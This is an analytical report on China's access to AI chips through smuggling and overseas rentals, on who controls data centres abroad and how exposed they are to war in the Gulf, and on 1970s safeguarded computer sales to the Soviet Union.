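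Zakaria's lower figure of 452,000 combines the Center for a New American Security's earlier estimate for 2024 with a simulation for 2025. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000. Most of the gap between the two totals comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

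Trade statistics separately support a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, although some of these servers may also appear in the known cases. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records for diverted chips and also concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume.

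### Rented chips

The amount of rented capacity is even more uncertain. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the US compute that Chinese companies rent at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual deals. The upper figure is all the capacity available to rent, whether or not Chinese companies use it. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's unidentified customers reduced this to 9 million. King thinks the real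 number is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

Zakaria's estimate of about a million comes from another Monte Carlo simulation. It assigns a range of sizes to each known project in Southeast Asia, adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The multiplier is close to guesswork and both estimates draw on many of the same reports, so the agreement with King's lower figure is only moderately reassuring.

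### How much rentals add to China's capacity

King writes that rentals could be raising China's computing capacity by over 60%, or by at least 80% if ChinaTalk's figure of a million is right. Those percentages seem too high if China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because renting 670,000 would add only 24%.

The explanation is that the 2.8 million already includes rented chips, as well as smuggled ones. King's percentages imply a much smaller starting point:

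670,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.1 million

1,000,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 million

The base for both of King's percentages is almost certainly the chips that China bought legally or made itself. Because King writes "over" 60% and "at least" 80%, a single base of about 1.1 million fits both, and it matches data from Epoch AI, on which King relies for other figures. Epoch AI's ownership count gives China just over 5% of 20 million, or a little over a million, and covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally. In its smuggling study, Epoch AI describes the 282,000 diverted H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production, which also implies about 1.1 million.

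ChinaTalk's figures show how much the choice of base matters.

| What the base includes | Size | Added by 670,000 rented | Added by 1,026,000 rented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 58% | 88% |
| Legal purchases and all domestic chips | 1.37 million | 49% | 75% |
| All of these plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

The last row is the best measure of what rentals contribute, because a smuggled chip still works for its new owner, though it may be harder to repair since Nvidia won't service it. By this measure, renting increases China's capacity by between a third and a little over half.

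### Counting workloads instead of chips

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated China's capacity from the work its computers do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* sets out this method, which also gives 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. ChinaTalk later gave the combined result as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

Corvino first estimated that running AI models for Chinese companies and their users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. The largest part is 50,000 for business customers, whose use Corvino set at 40% of American business use. Another 45,000 covers surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Hundreds of millions of casual chatbot users need only about 1,000. Because chips that serve users are sometimes idle, Corvino assumed they are busy 55% of the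 time and divided 237,000 by 0.55 to get 431,000.

For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, and increased this by half, assuming that Chinese companies understate their use. Extending the estimate to other developers gave 298 million chip-hours a year. Supplying those hours takes 128,000 H100-equivalents if training clusters run for four months a year and are 80% busy during that time.

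Together, inference and training need about 560,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

560,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million

This last step seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the earlier division by 55% already added idle chips to the 560,000. About 271,000 chips are at work: 237,000 for inference and a year-round average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's result. The 20% figure is also very uncertain. Corvino's method gives 5.6 million chips if the share is 10% and 1.9 million if it is 30%. The match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

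An official Chinese figure may be a better check on ChinaTalk's supply estimate. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited in a reader's comment on the estimate, put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That is between ChinaTalk's totals for the chips China owns, 1.37 million without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them.

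### Documented rentals

The best-documented deals are small compared with these totals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The two deals total about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of King's lower figure. Most of the rest of that figure depends on larger projects, of less certain size, for ByteDance and Alibaba.

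ByteDance was also renting computing capacity inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole*, citing The Information, reported that the company used Oracle's Nvidia chips and that China Telecom had similar arrangements with other providers. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor those in the United States.

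ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, Chinese developers moved more of their training there after Washington restricted the H20. They lease from non-Chinese operators because the 2023 controls also cover Chinese-owned sites abroad. Zakaria doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, since sending data over long distances causes delays, but these delays matter little if the chips that exchange data are at the same site.

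A customer can carry its data to a data centre instead of sending it over a network. Fortune (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. The Malaysian government said it was looking into the reports.

Malaysia has become the main location for such rentals. Notebookcheck reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth of AI processors in the first four months of 2025, a third more than in all of 2024. Contracted data-centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to *Caijing*'s *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would support over a million GB200s. But much of the contracted capacity is not yet running, and Chinese companies are not the only customers.

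Indonesia is a smaller location, and INF Tech's chips there remain the clearest example. A New York Times analysis counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* that companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had invested nearly $7.5 billion in such companies.

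### Which rentals were legal

Tan considered the rentals by INF Tech, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba legal under American law as of May 2026, because export controls applied to shipments of chips and not to their use over a network. *Caijing* lists three exceptions: renting controlled capacity without permission while on a US sanctions or export blacklist, hiding the customer's identity behind a shell company, and smuggling the chips on to China.

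In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, then accused Moonshot of using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. BIS's enforcement staff began a review a few days later, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). They listed the countries from which smugglers send chips to China and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely, even though remote use was not in itself illegal. Whether Moonshot broke the law therefore depends on how the chips reached Thailand and who rented them, neither of which the accusation settled.

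By November, Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before the new restrictions they expected, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Three days before that article, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers.

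BIS's rule of 19 November requires a licence once a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips exceed this limit about sevenfold if they are B200s, and Tencent's exceed it 45-fold. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also casts doubt on the legality of some older rentals, although Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about their legal status "contestable". The limit does not apply to the recommendation systems of social media companies and online shops, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance.

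## Data centres abroad, who controls them and how they fare in war

A Chinese company that rents an American-owned server in Malaysia depends on at least three parties. The Malaysian authorities can cut off the building's electricity, the server's owner can end the contract, and the US government can refuse to license replacement chips.

### Host, owner and supplier

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do alone | Time to take effect |
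| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host state | Inspect, tax or seize the site, demand data, cut the power | Run the owner's models or obtain new chips | Hours or days |
| Owner or operator | Switch off machines, drop customers, move work to another country | Override local courts and police | Minutes |
| Chip supplier's government | Set licence conditions, stop later deliveries | Switch off chips already delivered | Months or years |

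After a fire at an Amazon data centre in the UAE on 1 March 2026, the fire department shut off both the electricity supply and the generators, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The firefighters had good reason, but a host government could give the same order during a political dispute, and backup generators wouldn't help because the order would cover them too.

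A government that seized a data centre would gain less than the price of the equipment suggests. It would have working chips, but a careful operator encrypts its models and can delete the keys from abroad. The supplier's government would probably also block new deliveries, which would stop a half-built data centre from growing and harm a finished one more slowly.

The supplier's government can act faster if one of its own companies owns the data centre, because it can order that company to stop serving a customer.

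### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 to build large AI data centres in both countries. The main project was a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi covering 10 square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion" of the technology. The two governments reserved the computers for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and would strengthen know-your-customer checks on access.

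Besides making security promises, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. ETCentric, citing American newspapers, reported in *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* that G42 and its partners would match every dollar they invested in the Emirates with a dollar in the United States. In return, the UAE could import up to 500,000 AI chips a year. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, as at OpenAI's site in Texas, a year's allowance would use about 1 gigawatt, and filling the whole campus would take five years.

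Approvals for the Gulf's own companies started far below that. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that on 19 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A data centre with 35,000 of these chips would need roughly 70 megawatts. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. It did not specify the requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

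BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence, a big change from a campus reserved for American hyperscalers and approved providers. Eight American companies have the same privilege: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also have it for now. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, and the law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* that the usual restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users apply even to approved buyers.

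G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects both to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but its rule does not define the phrase. Washington is thus using its control over chips to influence who owns the data centres. Ownership matters in Abu Dhabi because the data centres' owner and the host government are nearly the same. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If an American operator at the site falls out with the government, it has no independent landlord to appeal to.

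The threat to withhold chips is strong at the moment because most of the campus does not exist yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned capacity, and that the site is entering commissioning. Humain is even further from its goal of more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, as its 35,000 chips would use about 1% of that.

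It is also unclear who will use the first buildings in Abu Dhabi. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* describes the original plan, in which G42 would pay for construction and OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centre. This first gigawatt was called Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's American building programme. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI still had not signed a lease. OpenAI says it is making good progress, and Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reports that it signed further agreements there in November on energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they do, the UAE, as an investor, will also have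 some influence over its tenant.

But the tenant has power too. Winston Ma, an AI investor and professor at New York University, told Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues that the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers (*Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*).

### Arguments for and against building abroad

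The American think tank Brookings is studying these risks in a project that Google's charitable arm helps to fund. The project's first paper, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), identifies four dangers: theft or sabotage, foreign jurisdiction, dependency and physical attack. It leaves estimates of how likely they are to later papers.

Theft is most serious where the data centre holds a leading AI model. Brookings worries especially about sites that develop such models, but sites that only run them are also exposed because they hold the weights. A thief can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere without anyone noticing, since the original stays in place.

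Even a friendly host country may legally compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Dependency would develop more slowly, but if much of America's AI industry came to rely on foreign sites, their hosts could use that in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might feel obliged to defend them militarily. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, although it concedes that AI data centres are unlikely to become so concentrated. Data centres are also much quicker to replace than chip factories.

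One argument for building data centres abroad is that they are hard to build in the United States. Power connections are slow, several states are considering moratoriums on new data centres, and some counties have already imposed them. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute adds three advantages of the Gulf in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026): state investors willing to spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a single gigawatt, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

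Location is probably the least important of the Gulf's advantages. Soliman calculates that a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150 to 200 for the US East Coast. The difference is at most 175 milliseconds. A chatbot that needs 18 milliseconds per token takes about seven seconds to write a 400-token answer, so the user would wait only about 2% less. The saving matters more for voice calls but not at all for training, so the case for training leading models in the Gulf depends almost entirely on money and electricity.

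ETCentric reports that supporters in the Trump administration also argued that the deals would win the Gulf market from China, while other officials saw a threat to national security. The commercial argument is not very persuasive in the short term. China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and has trouble meeting its own demand, so it could hardly have supplied enough for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

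### When a provider withdraws service

Customers in India, the Netherlands and Israel lost access to Microsoft services in 2025, each for a different reason. The services were mostly email and storage, but a provider can cut off rented AI chips in the same way.

Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, owns 49% of the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing them. EU sanctions had thus disrupted a company in India through an American provider that also does business in Europe. Nayara could challenge the suspension in an Indian court because Microsoft does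 business in India too.

The second customer was Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom the United States had sanctioned in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but that does not establish whether Microsoft or the court closed the account. Either way, the court's location in the Netherlands did not protect its prosecutor from American sanctions.

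In the Israeli case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. The Guardian and two partner publications reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's data but had found support for parts of the report in its own business records. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. A customer with that much warning and another provider available may lose little when a company cuts off its services.

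### Europe and China

European governments can inspect and tax the many American data centres on their soil, but they lack large providers of their own. Google, for example, is building an 840-megawatt campus near Skien in Norway, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. Norway will have a host country's powers over the campus, but Google will own it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, also lets US authorities demand data that American providers control, even when it is stored abroad. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European companies held about 15% of their home cloud market, down from 29% in 2017.

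The EU's main attempt to catch up in AI is its Gigafactories initiative, which aims to support large computing clusters across the bloc. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the Commission had postponed its formal call for proposals and that no construction had begun. They also estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

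Office software is easier to replace. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to move from Microsoft's programs to openDesk, a German-made alternative, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported. The move reduces the risk of another email cut-off but does not give Europe more AI chips.

China has solved more of the ownership problem. Foreign cloud companies there work through local operators, with Sinnet running Amazon's Beijing region and 21Vianet running Microsoft's cloud, so a Chinese company controls whether these services stay on. The government has also tried to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips.

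Even so, ChinaTalk's estimates imply that foreign designs still provide about half of the AI computing capacity that Chinese companies own. These companies also still depend on foreign hosts, foreign owners and American export policy for the capacity they rent abroad.

### Iran's attacks on data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility, saying that Amazon supported the US military. Banks and payment platforms were among the customers that lost service. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, the Modern War Institute reports, and Iran declared eighteen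 large technology companies legitimate targets.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the site confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the correct location, near an air base that hosts American troops. According to The Next Web (2026), a military spokesman said Iran would attack if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.

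Iran struck Amazon again in July, this time with missiles. European satellite images supported Iran's claim to have hit two data centres in the Bahraini towns of Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

The damage lasted much longer than a normal cloud outage. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones. (An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so a fault in one zone should not affect the others.) Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports permanent loss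 in Bahrain too, but the AWS statement that Haranas quotes applies only to the UAE zone. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other zones.

Customers with copies in an undamaged zone kept their data. But the attacks hit two of the three zones in the UAE and several in Bahrain, so spreading work across zones did not guarantee service. Amazon urged customers to move to other regions, and most did, using backups or data they could still reach.

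Some had no way to do so. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS machines, told customers in its status report *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their Bahrain databases could not run, move to another region or be restored from a backup. In September, it marked the incident "resolved" to tidy up its status page, but said the problem was continuing.

### What the war costs a data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first without taking the war with Iran into account. They also modelled two versions of the war.

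| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction delay | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE's returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place. The team calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they seem too optimistic about insurance. The team cites one estimate that Gulf war insurance rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5% of the amount covered, which is five times the rate the model assumes for a prolonged war. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion, which suggests about $3 billion for 100 megawatts. Insuring all of it at 5% instead of 1% would cost an extra $120 million a year. Over twelve years, at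 the model's discount rate of 6%, this would amount to about $1 billion before tax, or a tenth of what the American site is worth. Insurers are unlikely to charge wartime rates for that long, but even two or three years would noticeably reduce the UAE site's value.

The scenarios also leave out the loss of a working data centre. At the team's revenue figure of nearly $200 million a month, an outage as long as Amazon's would cost the owner over $1 billion in revenue. Insurance on the building and machines may not cover that loss.

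The model may, by contrast, overstate construction delays. Khazna, the G42 company building the Abu Dhabi campus, said in September that the first 200 megawatts were still on schedule for the end of the year, and it has since finished the buildings. But the project has had exceptional government support, so this result may not apply to an ordinary developer.

Soliman argued in May that the attacks had not frightened investors, and compared the Gulf with Taiwan, which built its chip industry under the threat of invasion. The evidence since then has been mixed. OpenAI's lease remained unsigned in September, and an adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were going ahead while others waited. Yet Amazon, the company Iran had hit hardest, announced that it would offer up to 50 megawatts in a new Saudi AI zone by 2028.

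### Defending large sites or spreading them out

Planned data centres are becoming large enough to interest military planners. In the Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars point to proposed American campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. They argue that if a few dozen such sites come to support much of the economy, one attack could harm thousands of organisations, and governments will have to protect the sites against sabotage, hacking and missiles. They expect distance to protect most American and Chinese sites from all but the most aggressive attacks. Smaller countries have less protection. Vogt and Kollars suggest that in a war over Taiwan, China might try to capture the island's AI data centres intact, or press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centres there.

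Soliman describes two ways to defend such sites against air attack. A government can place interceptors around each large cluster or rely on national air defences that also protect cities, power stations and military bases. Defending a few points is usually easier than defending a whole country. Soliman suggests that a 50-megawatt site for local businesses may not justify special protection, whereas a 5-gigawatt cluster begins to resemble strategic infrastructure.

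The Gulf's defences stopped most of what Iran fired. By 6 May 2026, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit something, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 did. Soliman concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But a 5% failure rate still leaves a single valuable site at risk, because an attacker can send more drones. If each has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit passes 50% at 14 drones and reaches 95% at 60.

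A simple calculation shows why some writers prefer dispersal. Suppose an attacker divides n drones equally among k sites of the same size, each drone has a probability p of getting through, and a single hit disables a site. Then:

expected share of capacity lost = 1 − (1 − p)^(n/k)

If 60 drones attack and each has a 5% chance of getting through, the expected loss is 95% for a single site and 26% for ten sites. To reduce its expected loss to 26%, the single site would need defences that let through about one drone in 200 instead of one in 20.

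The assumption that one hit disables a site is too pessimistic for a campus of separate buildings spread over 10 square miles. It is more realistic if the buildings share a substation or cooling plant, because losing such equipment can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings. Giving each building its own power and cooling therefore provides some of the benefit of dispersal, but it costs more.

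Before the Iran war, *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) called for a military doctrine for data centres that would spread essential computing over distant sites, keep the most important government work on American soil and set rules for responding to attacks. Rough cited a 2021 fire at the French company OVHcloud that took about 3.6 million websites offline. Rough also cited South Korea's military, which had moved more than a thousand computer systems into one centre. North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files.

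The UAE appears to be moving in the same direction. Six people familiar with its plans told Reuters in September that it was revising the 5-gigawatt project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work on the project was proceeding as planned. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7% to a data centre's cost. Brookings doubts that even expensive defences would reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones.

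When computing is dispersed, each site needs its own grid connection, guards and staff, and may have too few chips to train the largest models efficiently. Running trained models is easier to divide among sites, because each can answer requests independently.

Sites across the UAE would also remain within range of the same missiles. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by moving to other regions, which suggests that a backup in another country protects better than one in another emirate. But some governments require companies to keep certain data in the country, which may leave those companies with nowhere safe to back it up.

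## Computers sold to the Soviet Union on condition of civilian use

A government that licenses the export of a computer normally loses most of its control over the machine on delivery, but in the 1970s the United States tried to keep some. American and British companies sold large computers to Soviet institutes and state enterprises on condition that Western engineers could monitor how the machines were used, sometimes for years. The historian Mario Daniels reconstructs these sales from diplomatic cables and congressional hearings in *Safeguarding Détente*, reprinted in *Einblicke / Insights* (Bellotti, Daniels and Shin, 2024). The hardest case was a computer for the Soviet weather service, because weather forecasting and weapons design require much the same calculations.

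### The arithmetic of weather and weapons

A weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. It uses the values in each box and its neighbours to calculate how the air there will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation with the new values until it reaches the time being forecast. A weapons designer's program can divide a bomb into boxes in the same way and track the density, pressure and speed of the metal and hot gas inside. Its time steps last tiny fractions of a second, and it also has to track neutrons and radiation, but both programs spend most of their time adding and multiplying long arrays of numbers.

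Extra detail is expensive. Halving the distance between grid points doubles the number of boxes in each of three dimensions, which makes eight times as many boxes. The time steps must also be half as long, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one box in a single step. The program therefore takes twice as many steps, and the total work rises by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

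A forecast that uses 100,000 boxes and 500 operations per box at each ten-minute step needs 144 steps, or 7.2 billion operations, to cover one day. Time magazine reported in 1977 that the best design in the Soviet bloc's Ryad series, not yet in use, could perform 1.5 million operations a second, while the American Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million. At those speeds, the Ryad would finish the forecast in 80 minutes and the Cyber in ten. Halving the time step and the grid spacing in all three dimensions would require 16 times as many operations. The Ryad would then need over 21 hours to predict one day's weather, and the Cyber two hours and 40 minutes.

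Forecasters can halve only the horizontal grid spacing, which multiplies the computation by eight instead of 16. Weapons designers can often save more. If a device is round, they can model it in two dimensions, or even one, and halving the spacing then multiplies the computation by eight or four. A computer too slow for a good forecast may still be useful for weapons work, so a seller cannot separate the two uses simply by choosing a slower machine.

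The Cyber 76, earlier called the CDC 7600, had both civilian and military customers. American policy since 1964 had been to deny France help with its nuclear weapons. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Henry Kissinger recommended an exception to let the French Atomic Energy Commission, which designed those weapons, buy a CDC 7600.

### Dubna and Serpukhov

CoCom had controlled computers since 1958, but Soviet physicists obtained some Western machines legally. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, served scientists from across the communist world. JINR's chronology, *Development of computer technology in LCTA (1958-1999)*, lists a CDC 1604A, made by the Minnesota company Control Data, among the institute's equipment in 1968. The institute added a CDC 6200 in 1972 and upgraded it to a two-processor CDC 6500 in 1976.

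It is unclear how the first of these sales won approval. The hobbyist historian michalbrennek, in *Control Data Corporation*, looked for a licence document and found none, but thinks the 1604A was old enough by 1968 to be approved. Control Data had delivered the first 1604 in 1960 and had since released the much faster 6600. Daniels writes that computers were under a strict embargo until 1971, but this can be true only of the more powerful ones.

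The institute at Serpukhov wanted better computers because it had the world's largest proton accelerator, which produced more data than Soviet machines could easily handle. Britain's International Computers Limited (ICL) offered it two 1906A computers. A cabinet committee paper, *ICL Computers for the Soviet Union* (The National Archives, 1968), shows that British ministers were discussing the company's Soviet business by May 1968. The Soviets were even more interested in Control Data's 6600, which was about five times as fast as the 1906A.

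American officials feared that either machine might be used for work on nuclear tests. In November 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission drew up the first list of safeguards that might prevent this, but the government could not agree on whether they would work. It refused a licence for the 6600 in the summer of 1970, and in November it vetoed the British sale in CoCom.

Edward Heath, the British prime minister, raised the sale with President Nixon in Washington in December 1970. For months afterwards, the State Department supported a sale with safeguards while the Defense Department opposed any sale. In March 1971 members of Parliament asked whether Nixon had demanded on-site inspections, and Heath declined to give details (Hansard, 1971). Nixon approved the sale in May on condition that Britain enforce the safeguards. On 2 July Heath told Parliament that the Americans had dropped their objection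 to the computers, worth over £5 million (Hansard, 1971).

A panel of experts had advised Nixon's government on how much misuse it could tolerate. The panel thought that diverting less than about 25% of the computers' capacity, over two years or more, would not be worth the effort of hiding it. Foreign scientists at Serpukhov would probably notice a larger diversion because their work would suffer. The panel called the risk low but not zero. Later agreements also used the 25% figure.

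Kissinger turned the Serpukhov compromise into a general policy with the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247*, signed on 14 March 1974. The memorandum measured computers by processing data rate (PDR), roughly the number of bits a processor can handle in a second. Like today's TPP, PDR reflects both the speed of a chip and the length of the numbers it works on. The memorandum raised the limit for fairly routine sales from 8 million to 32 million bits a second. Computers above that limit needed individual review and a "demonstrably peaceful" use.

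Even when machines were below the limit, the seller had to visit the larger ones every month and report on them. The full text is in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), a file of official papers. The file also shows that technology for making computers remained under much tighter control than the computers themselves.

### How the safeguards worked

The Soviet travel agency Intourist wanted two IBM computers to handle bookings for up to 11 million travellers a year. A Pentagon-led task force studied the proposal and drafted detailed terms for the sale. Assistant Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth (1975) sent the task force's report to the commerce secretary with a covering note, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*. The US government rejected this version of the sale but approved a smaller one on similar terms in 1976.

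Intourist first had to sign a statement describing the computers' workload and promising to use them only for civil purposes. It would also tell IBM about any significant change, and ask the US government before passing the equipment on. The task force compared the declared workload with the size of the system, because spare capacity makes secret use possible. IBM had proposed 48 of its advanced disk drives, but the task force thought Intourist could start with 24 and add more when it could show a need.

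After installation, Western IBM employees would work at the site for at least three years, and for longer if Intourist's business still took up less than 75% of the computer's time. They could enter the computer room at any time and see the documentation for every program. Intourist could not modify or replace IBM's operating system without permission, because the operating system recorded how the computer's time was used.

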